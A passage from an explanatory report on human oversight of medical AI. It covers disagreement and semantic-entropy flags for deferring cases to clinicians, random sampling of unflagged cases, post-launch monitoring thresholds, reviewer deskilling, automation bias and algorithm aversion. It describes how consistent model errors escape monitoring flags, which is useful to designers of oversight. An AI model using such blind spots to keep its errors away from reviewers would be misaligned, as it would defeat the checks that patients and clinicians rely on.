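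The model also has to answer each version without seeing its other answers. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens otherwise. They gave medical exam questions to three copies of an open model, each playing a different specialist. The copies answered, read a summary of all three analyses, and answered again.

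The researchers used AUROC to measure how well disagreement among the copies identified wrong final answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 50%. Across three models and two sets of questions, disagreement scored 62% to 69% before the copies conferred and 54% to 57% afterwards. A copy that disagreed with the other two switched to their answer 59% to 72% of the time if it had been right, and 63% to 78% of the time if it had been wrong. The extra agreement after conferring was therefore very weak evidence that the answer was right.

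### Error against the share handled automatically

A lower threshold sends more cases to people and usually leaves fewer errors among the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction. If dᵢ is the disagreement on case i and t is the threshold, then

coverage = (cases with dᵢ ≤ t) / (all cases)

remaining error rate = (wrong answers among cases with dᵢ ≤ t) / (cases with dᵢ ≤ t)

The institution can plot a curve by calculating the coverage and error rate at every threshold, using past cases with known outcomes. If the flags were random, the error rate would be the same at any coverage. If the flags were perfect, the error rate would reach zero once the institution had flagged as many cases as the model gets wrong.

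Real flags fall in between. Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, was wrong on 16.7% of US medical licensing questions. Without the 20% of questions that had the most initial disagreement, its error rate was 10.2%. This means the model was wrong on about 43% of the questions set aside, and reviewers would have to make enough fewer errors on them to justify their time.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives a steeper curve, based on the model's confidence in each answer instead of disagreement between answers:

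| Share handled automatically | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
| 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

The first 243 cases reviewed would include 64 errors, or about one in four. The next 548 would include the other 25, or about one in 22. An institution should stop lowering its threshold when reviewing the next group of cases would no longer prevent enough harm to justify the cost, which may be long before the error rate reaches zero.

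### How well disagreement predicts error

Disagreement is easy to count when the model picks from a list, but "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

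H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more groups with different meanings. With ten answers per question, its AUROC averaged 79% across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 69% for an entropy measure that treated different wordings as different answers.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, applied the method to 706 questions about medical images, asking each one 15 times. GPT-4o was right on 51.7% of all questions and on 76.3% of the 334 whose entropy was at most 0.3. Accuracy rose less for the newer GPT-4.1, from 54.8% to 63.8%, but more questions (499) met the same entropy limit.

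Much of GPT-4o's gain came from filtering out questions about abnormalities. On the larger of the two image collections, the filter kept 305 of 500 questions and raised accuracy from 59.0% to 79.0%. GPT-4o had answered only 13.6% of the 125 abnormality questions correctly, and the filter kept just 11 of them. Sending all 125 to a radiologist would have left 375 questions with an accuracy of 74.1%, with no need to ask GPT-4o each question 15 times. An institution should try a simple rule like this before it pays for repeated answers.

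Copying a threshold from another study also requires care. Wienholt and colleagues used logarithms to base 10, so the entropy can't exceed 0.301 when there are two possible answers. If a model outputs "emergency" nine times and "appointment" six times, the entropy is 0.292, and a threshold of 0.3 would let the case pass without human review.

How the institution repeats the question also matters. When the model answered each question five times, reasoning step by step each time, Nguyen and colleagues found an AUROC of 74% to 78% on the US questions and 66% to 70% on Vietnamese ones. When the model gave only the letter of its answer, disagreement among three repeats had an AUROC of 51% to 54%, little better than chance.

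Other results are also mixed. *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* found that answers that stayed the same across trials were significantly more likely to be right, but the models' stated confidence was not a reliable guide. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models found no significant difference in repeatability between ChatGPT-4's right and wrong diagnoses under four of five prompts.

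The probabilities a model assigns to its answers often predict errors better than the confidence it states in words, and getting them takes only one run. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the probability that GPT-4o assigned to its chosen answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 87%. But answers with high probabilities can still be wrong. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, between 1.7% and 12.8% were wrong, depending on the model.

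If a model already provides useful probabilities, disagreement may add little. Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, studied 811 patients with two images each. When they kept the classifier's predictions for the 731 patients it was most confident about, 67 were wrong, compared with about 85 for a random choice of patients. Taking the disagreement between the two images into account also left 67 errors. One reason is that high average confidence limits how much the scores can differ. If two scores average 95%, both must lie between 90% and 100%. The result may not apply to a language model given two wordings of a note, so a clinic that uses one should run the comparison itself.

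### Systems that learn when to defer

A method called learning to defer accounts for how well the reviewer would do, which disagreement and confidence don't measure. Developers train a second program on past cases, using both the model's and the clinicians' answers, to predict who should decide each new case.

In 2023, researchers tested such a system on past cases from breast screening in the UK. It produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists with arbitration, missed cancers at the same rate, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms for only three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

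*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%, and a program that learned to choose between them did no better than the AI, at 92.0%. Adding a third option, sending the X-ray to a radiologist with the AI's advice, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to people. A single hospital reader may gain less, because Sun and colleagues pooled several radiologists' readings into one and because 97.5% was the best result from about 40 configurations.

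If a language model chooses which cases people review, the selection depends heavily on which model is used. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), three models could decide a case, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. Given the same evidence, any two of them chose differently in 33.5% to 61.5% of cases.

### Errors that raise no flag

Farquhar and colleagues warned that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. We can calculate how common unflagged errors are from Nguyen and colleagues' results for the US questions. In this table, a question is flagged unless all three copies initially agreed.

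| Model | Questions flagged | Error rate, flagged | Error rate, unflagged | Share of all errors without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19% | 41% | 10% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 40% | 6% | 58% |

Flagged answers are wrong much more often than unflagged ones. But the most accurate model's errors are the least likely to be flagged, so even perfect reviewers could correct fewer than half of them if they checked only flagged answers.

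Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern on general knowledge and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model repeated it in all 15 extra samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 82% to 92%, but the self-consistent ones with an AUROC of 36% to 54%.

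Comparing a model's answers to two wordings of the same question can also miss errors. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) worded each of 1,664 questions about real patients' records in two ways. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B, got 78 questions wrong on the first wording, but its two answers differed in meaning on only about 45 questions. The comparison would therefore have missed at least 33 of the 78 errors, or 42%.

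Confidence has the same weakness. In a second test, Nazarov and colleagues set the confidence threshold on one group of patients and applied it to others. Of 265 patients with cancer, 46 had a "benign" result with confidence high enough to skip review.

A second model from another developer can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But the overlap can be much larger. In the test on Colombian law described earlier, models that got the same question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. The institution should measure the overlap on its own cases before it relies on a second model.

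### Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

Random sampling can reveal errors that no flag detects, because every unflagged case has the same chance of selection. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. Finding one error raises that limit to about 1.6%, and finding three raises it to about 2.6%. If a clinic lets 900 cases a week through without review, an error rate of 1% still means nine errors a week.

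This calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every error. If they recognize only 80%, finding no errors in 300 cases puts the limit at 1.25%. Reviewers should judge each sampled case before they see the model's answer, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. When the outcome will become known later, the institution should wait for it and correct the count.

The limit also applies only to the group the sample came from. If 30 of the 300 patients are children and the reviewers find no errors among them, the error rate for children could still be almost 10%. A clinic that wants the 1% limit for children has to sample 300 of them.

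### Estimating the workload

The reviewers' workload is the number of flagged and sampled cases multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 cases a week, flags 10% of them and randomly samples 60 of the others. At five minutes each, the 160 reviews take about 13 hours a week, and the random sample reaches 300 cases in five weeks. If the clinic flags 25% of cases instead, the reviews take about 26 hours a week.

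The flag rate is hard to guess from a model's accuracy. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording changed 8% to 23% of the answers that four systems gave about pathology images, with no detectable change in accuracy. At those rates, reviewing just the clinic's flagged cases would take 7 to 19 hours a week.

Reviewers may spend some of that time on false alarms. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) used disagreement between two models to select items for review. It selected 772 items from 400 reports, or 21.4% of the items the models had extracted. The program that compared the answers sometimes counted two phrasings of the same diagnosis as a disagreement. Improving such a program may save more time than raising the threshold, and it doesn't leave more real disagreements unreviewed.

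An institution can vary how much human review each case gets. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, an AI risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, this reduced the reading workload by 44.3% compared with having two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

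### Monitoring after launch

The institution should rerun its accuracy tests and consistency checks whenever anything about the model changes, even if the change seems purely technical. Saukkoriipi and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1-70B, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1% with 4-bit numbers, but to 65.1% with 8-bit numbers, even though the 8-bit version is less compressed. The loss of accuracy was therefore not predictable from the amount of compression.

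A threshold can also flag a different share of patients on new equipment. Nazarov and colleagues set a threshold to flag about 10% of patients, but it flagged only 4% to 8% on scanners they had not used to set it.

Between updates, the institution should track the flag rate, the errors in the random sample and the reviewers' errors on flagged cases. It should decide in advance which results it will act on, because staff who depend on a system may explain away a bad month. The table continues the earlier example of 1,000 cases, in which the model makes 45 errors on the 900 unflagged cases and people working alone would make 200 errors on all 1,000.

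| Measure | Expected | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 cases | 100 | Investigate below 70 or above 130 |
| Errors in 300 randomly chosen unflagged cases | 15 | Pause this version and return to the previous one at 25 |
| The same | 15 | Pause the system and let staff decide at 57 |

If the error rate on unflagged cases is still 5%, a sample of 300 has about a 1% chance of reaching the limit of 25 errors and causing a needless pause. If the rate has doubled to 10%, there is about an 86% chance that one sample will reach the limit and reveal the increase.

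The error limit for returning the work to staff is higher because staff make errors too. If reviewers get 30 of the 100 flagged cases wrong, as in the earlier example, people would make about 170 errors on the other 900, or 19%, which is 57 errors in a sample of 300. A model whose error rate has doubled to 10% needs repair, but giving its cases to staff would nearly double the errors again. A single dangerous mistake, such as a tenfold overdose, may still justify an immediate pause while someone looks for the cause.

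A falling flag rate does not necessarily mean that the model has improved. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models with similar benchmark scores, those that applied medical concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes. If a new version halves the number of flags, the institution should wait for results from the random sample before reducing the number of reviewers.

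### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Review and pauses are only useful if staff can still make good decisions without the model. The best-known evidence that they may not be able to comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, in the three months before the centers introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

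The study was not randomized, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

Later evidence about deskilling is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. For the inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates before and after the AI period were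 no different. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also still examined every patient themselves, whereas reviewers who see only flagged cases would get little practice with ordinary ones. Flagged cases can also differ greatly from the usual mix. In the second test by Nazarov and colleagues, 58% of the flagged patients had cancer, compared with 33% of all patients.

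The random sample can give reviewers the practice they are missing, because they judge its ordinary cases without seeing the model's answer. It also measures their skill. If eight reviewers share 60 sampled cases a week, each judges about 390 a year. Comparing the two halves of the year would probably reveal a drop in one reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 70%, but not from 80% to 77%. To detect a smaller decline, the institution would have to combine the results of all eight.

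## Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Reviewers often agree with wrong answers, so they don't correct them. In several experiments, doctors did much worse when an AI system gave them a wrong answer than when it gave them a right one, even if they had training in AI or years of experience. The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's, although it doesn't always help.

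Automation bias can lead reviewers to act on wrong advice, or to miss something because the system did not mention it. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision-support software. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

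Reviewers also accept wrong answers from people. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

### Acting on wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

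| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the wrong suggestions, and 12 in 40 is a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have. They also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the results don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion.

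If the same rates applied to a system that is wrong on 5% of mammograms, very experienced radiologists would be right about 80% of the time, only two percentage points less than with a perfect system. But they would still be wrong on more than half of the mammograms the system got wrong, and reviewers are there to catch those errors.

Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

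*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two experiments with written cases. In the first (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Consistency checks may not flag errors of this kind.

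In the second, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. One patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The planted diagnosis was ALS, which is fatal, and the advice cited a muscle test that was not in the file.

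The physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. That 11.6-point gap is an average over six cases, and the flawed advice contained errors in only three of them. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so some may never have seen the errors.

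### Missing what the system did not mention

Ten mammogram readers in the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time with AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally see.

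Case-by-case review could create the same problem. If staff learn that flagged cases are the risky ones, they may look less carefully at an unflagged case that reaches them for another reason. When reviewers get a random sample of unflagged cases along with the flagged ones, they should therefore not be able to tell which are which.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions without help. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answers.

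The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 736 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong. However, they did no better than CORA alone, which fits the earlier finding that people seldom improve on a system more accurate than they are.

The next table covers the questions on which either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both.

| What the physician did | Thought a source supported CORA | Thought no source did |
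|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to trust answers with supportive sources. When most of the physicians rating a question saw a supportive source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But some sources covered the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and physicians found wrong answers with these sources the hardest to reject.

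The difference between 35% and 92% is large, but it comes from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't randomize which answers had supportive sources. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated the sources more favorably.

### Monitors who correct the wrong cases

Active reviewers can also miss the worst errors. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an experiment in which 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a national mathematics test. For each teenager, they received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, and both sources were equally accurate. Of the participants, 184 could adjust the recommendation and 108 had to submit it unchanged.

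People who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't change anything. They adjusted 64% of the better recommendations but only 60% of the worst quarter, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. Their changes to the worst ones were also smaller (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the better ones).

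A likely reason is that participants had the same nine facts about each teenager as the model. A recommendation is far off when a teenager does much better or worse than those facts suggest, and nothing in the profile reveals this. Experts with information the model lacks might do better. But if reviewers see only the information the model used, an institution can't assume that they will notice the model's largest mistakes.

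Reviewers may also fail to notice that a whole system is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), 48 physicians judged recorded heart sounds with the help of an AI that became steadily less reliable. Their trust in it fell slightly, but so did their confidence in themselves. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported the decline without prompting, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes. An institution therefore needs to measure the error rate, as described in the previous section, instead of waiting for staff to complain.

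### What a reviewer sees when the model contradicts itself

In the earlier voting example, a model recommended emergency care for two of five wordings of a patient's note and an appointment for the other three. A reviewer who sees only the majority answer and a fluent explanation of it cannot know that the model also recommended emergency care.

A good explanation from a language model is weak evidence that its answer is right, because the model can also write one for a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct and, separately, why a wrong answer was correct. They then showed 308 people one answer to each of several questions. When the answer came with an explanation, people agreed with 78.2% of the right answers and 82.8% of the wrong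 ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which may be why people agreed with the wrong answers more often.

People do accept fewer wrong answers when they can see a contradiction in the explanation. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of the others.

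A visible contradiction led some people to reject a wrong answer, but about seven in ten still accepted it. This result is only suggestive, because the contradictions arose by chance on three questions. They were also easy to find, since both statements were in one short paragraph. A contradiction between two separate runs can be noticed only if someone compares the answers.

Automation bias can make reviewing flagged cases much less useful. In the earlier example of 100 flagged cases, the better reviewers prevented one error per 20 reviews. If they accepted nearly all of the model's answers, they might correct five errors but change three right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of only one error prevented per 50 reviews.

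### Judging before seeing the answer

If reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the model's answer, the answer can't influence it. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. In the last case, a supposed AI system gave an assessment that contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

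The advantage mostly disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Then 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% in the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other two cases, where the system was right, the first group did worse when judging alone. In that group, 35.1% got both cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen the system's assessments.

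Other studies, however, suggest that it helps to make a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. In one that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicting how defendants would behave before trial were most accurate if they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In another, people identifying the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal resisted wrong advice better if they answered first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports a similar result for trainee teachers, who benefited mainly when the AI was wrong.

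Trials with physicians have not found a clear overall benefit from judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two groups was not significant overall, but those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. Bihorac reports that judging first did not improve overall accuracy in the study of heart sounds either.

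These results are compatible if judging first helps mainly when the AI is wrong. The model that Everett and colleagues used scored about as well alone as the physicians did with its help, so the physicians had few bad answers to resist and many good ones to learn from. The model is wrong unusually often on flagged cases, so an institution could ask for a first judgment on those cases only. The extra time may be small, since physicians who went first in that trial took about a minute longer on cases that lasted ten to eleven minutes.

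The reviewer's judgment should not go into the model's prompt. When Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had received them and 3% of cases where it had not. A reviewer might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, when the model may only be repeating what it was given.

The software should also save the first judgment. The institution can then count how often the model's answer led a reviewer to correct a mistake and how often it led one to abandon a right answer. Since the people in Agudo and colleagues' experiment lost most of their advantage when they reconsidered, the institution could also let the first judgment stand unless the reviewer can name the fact that changed their mind. Chanda and colleagues suggest a similar check before any revision, but it remains untested.

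### Showing the conflicting answers side by side

The obvious remedy for a model's contradictory answers is to show them to reviewers. In the example above, the screen would show that the model recommended the emergency department twice and an appointment three times, with the reasons it gave for each. None of the experiments described here tested this. The study by Kim and colleagues supports it indirectly, because people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see a contradiction. The software that Everett and colleagues used showed where the physician and the AI disagreed, but both groups with AI saw this display, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped.

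In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranked list did not significantly improve accuracy. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when they were shown a single wrong diagnosis.

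GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, which may explain part of that gap. A ranked list also differs from a display of contradictory answers because it presents one diagnosis as the most likely. Still, the result shows that people don't always consider the alternatives on the screen. Showing the two answers in random order, without marking one as the system's choice, might lead people to consider both, but someone would have to test that.

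An institution can run that test on its own flagged cases by randomly showing reviewers the majority answer, both answers, or neither. It should count separately how many wrong answers they catch and how many right answers they reject, because a display that makes reviewers doubt every answer can lead them to reject more right ones. If reviewers catch 35% of wrong answers with one display and 55% with another, a trial would need about 93 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model is wrong on 35% of flagged cases, each group would need about 270 cases, and more if only a few reviewers take part.

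### Explanations and sources

In the best result for explanations, also from Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). On cases where the model's correctness was the same in all three formats, the explanations had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favored explanations, so they may help, but probably by less than 12 points.

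Other studies are less favorable to explanations. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray the biased model had relied on, but this did little to restore their accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong. The reader's knowledge probably matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people can treat it as part of the evidence for the answer.

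Links to sources had a better effect in the study by Kim and colleagues. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. This seems to conflict with Chanda and colleagues' finding that sources can make wrong answers harder to reject. Although 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never clicked on a link, the results may differ because the links led to generally accurate pages, some of which contradicted the wrong answer, whereas CORA's citations were passages it had picked to support its answer. A reviewer is therefore likely to learn more from a source that the model did not choose, such as the patient's full record.

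### Training

It is unknown whether training helps. Qazi and colleagues showed that a 20-hour course did not prevent the harm. The course may still have reduced it, but every physician in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Choosing reviewers who are skeptical of AI may not work either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), most physicians gave more of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. They did so regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was.

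Dratsch suggested other measures to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment did not show that these measures work. The earlier evidence on feedback gives some reason to think practice would help more than lectures, since people working with AI did better in studies where they were given the right answer after each case.

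An institution can combine such practice with a test by adding past cases with known outcomes and wrong model answers to the reviewers' queue. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones, and they should learn the right answer afterwards. The test cases must not affect any patient's care. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 56% and 81%. The institution should also include past cases that the model got right, because reviewers who reject every answer would catch all the planted errors too. Planted errors should be rare, since reviewers who expect them often may be more alert than in ordinary work.

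## Why people abandon an accurate model after seeing it err

Reviewers sometimes accept wrong answers too readily, but many people who watch a model make mistakes go back to a less accurate human, even when they have seen the model outperform the human. This is a mistake if the institution already counted such errors when it measured the model's accuracy, but it can be good judgment if the error reveals something the tests missed.

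### Choosing the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" and reported five studies with 2,367 people. In the first, participants and a statistical model used the same facts, such as test scores and work experience, to estimate how well business students had done relative to their classmates. The researchers randomly assigned participants to make 15 practice forecasts, watch the model make them, do both, or skip this stage. Those who practiced or watched learned the right answer after each forecast. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

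In all four studies that made the comparison, people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even in a study where the alternative was another participant's forecasts. Two of the four studies used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

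Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than those who had never seen it forecast. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model after seeing it perform. In the largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, and people got only two. Yet seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing people's larger errors lowered confidence in people in only one.

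Unrealistic hopes do not fully explain why people abandon the model. Some participants in the largest study thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not watched the model chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### A little control

The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' percentiles on a mathematics test and learned beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

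More people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a later study, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust, compared with 71% when they could change its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with 5, and 68% with 2. In another study, people used the model for a round and then learned how far off the forecasts had been. Those who could adjust the forecasts stayed about as satisfied as before, while those who couldn't became less satisfied.

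Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found the same benefit from letting people adjust the model's predictions when 280 people predicted bicycle rentals. Showing people how the model used each fact, such as temperature or time of day, had no significant effect on whether they chose it.

We can roughly estimate how much this control reduces error by combining two of the 2018 studies. In one round, the average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who chose to use the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who made small adjustments, and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. If 47% of people use a fixed model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is about 21.5. If 71% use an adjustable one, it is about 19.8. This calculation is only illustrative, because people chose their own method and the more careful forecasters may have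 chosen the model.

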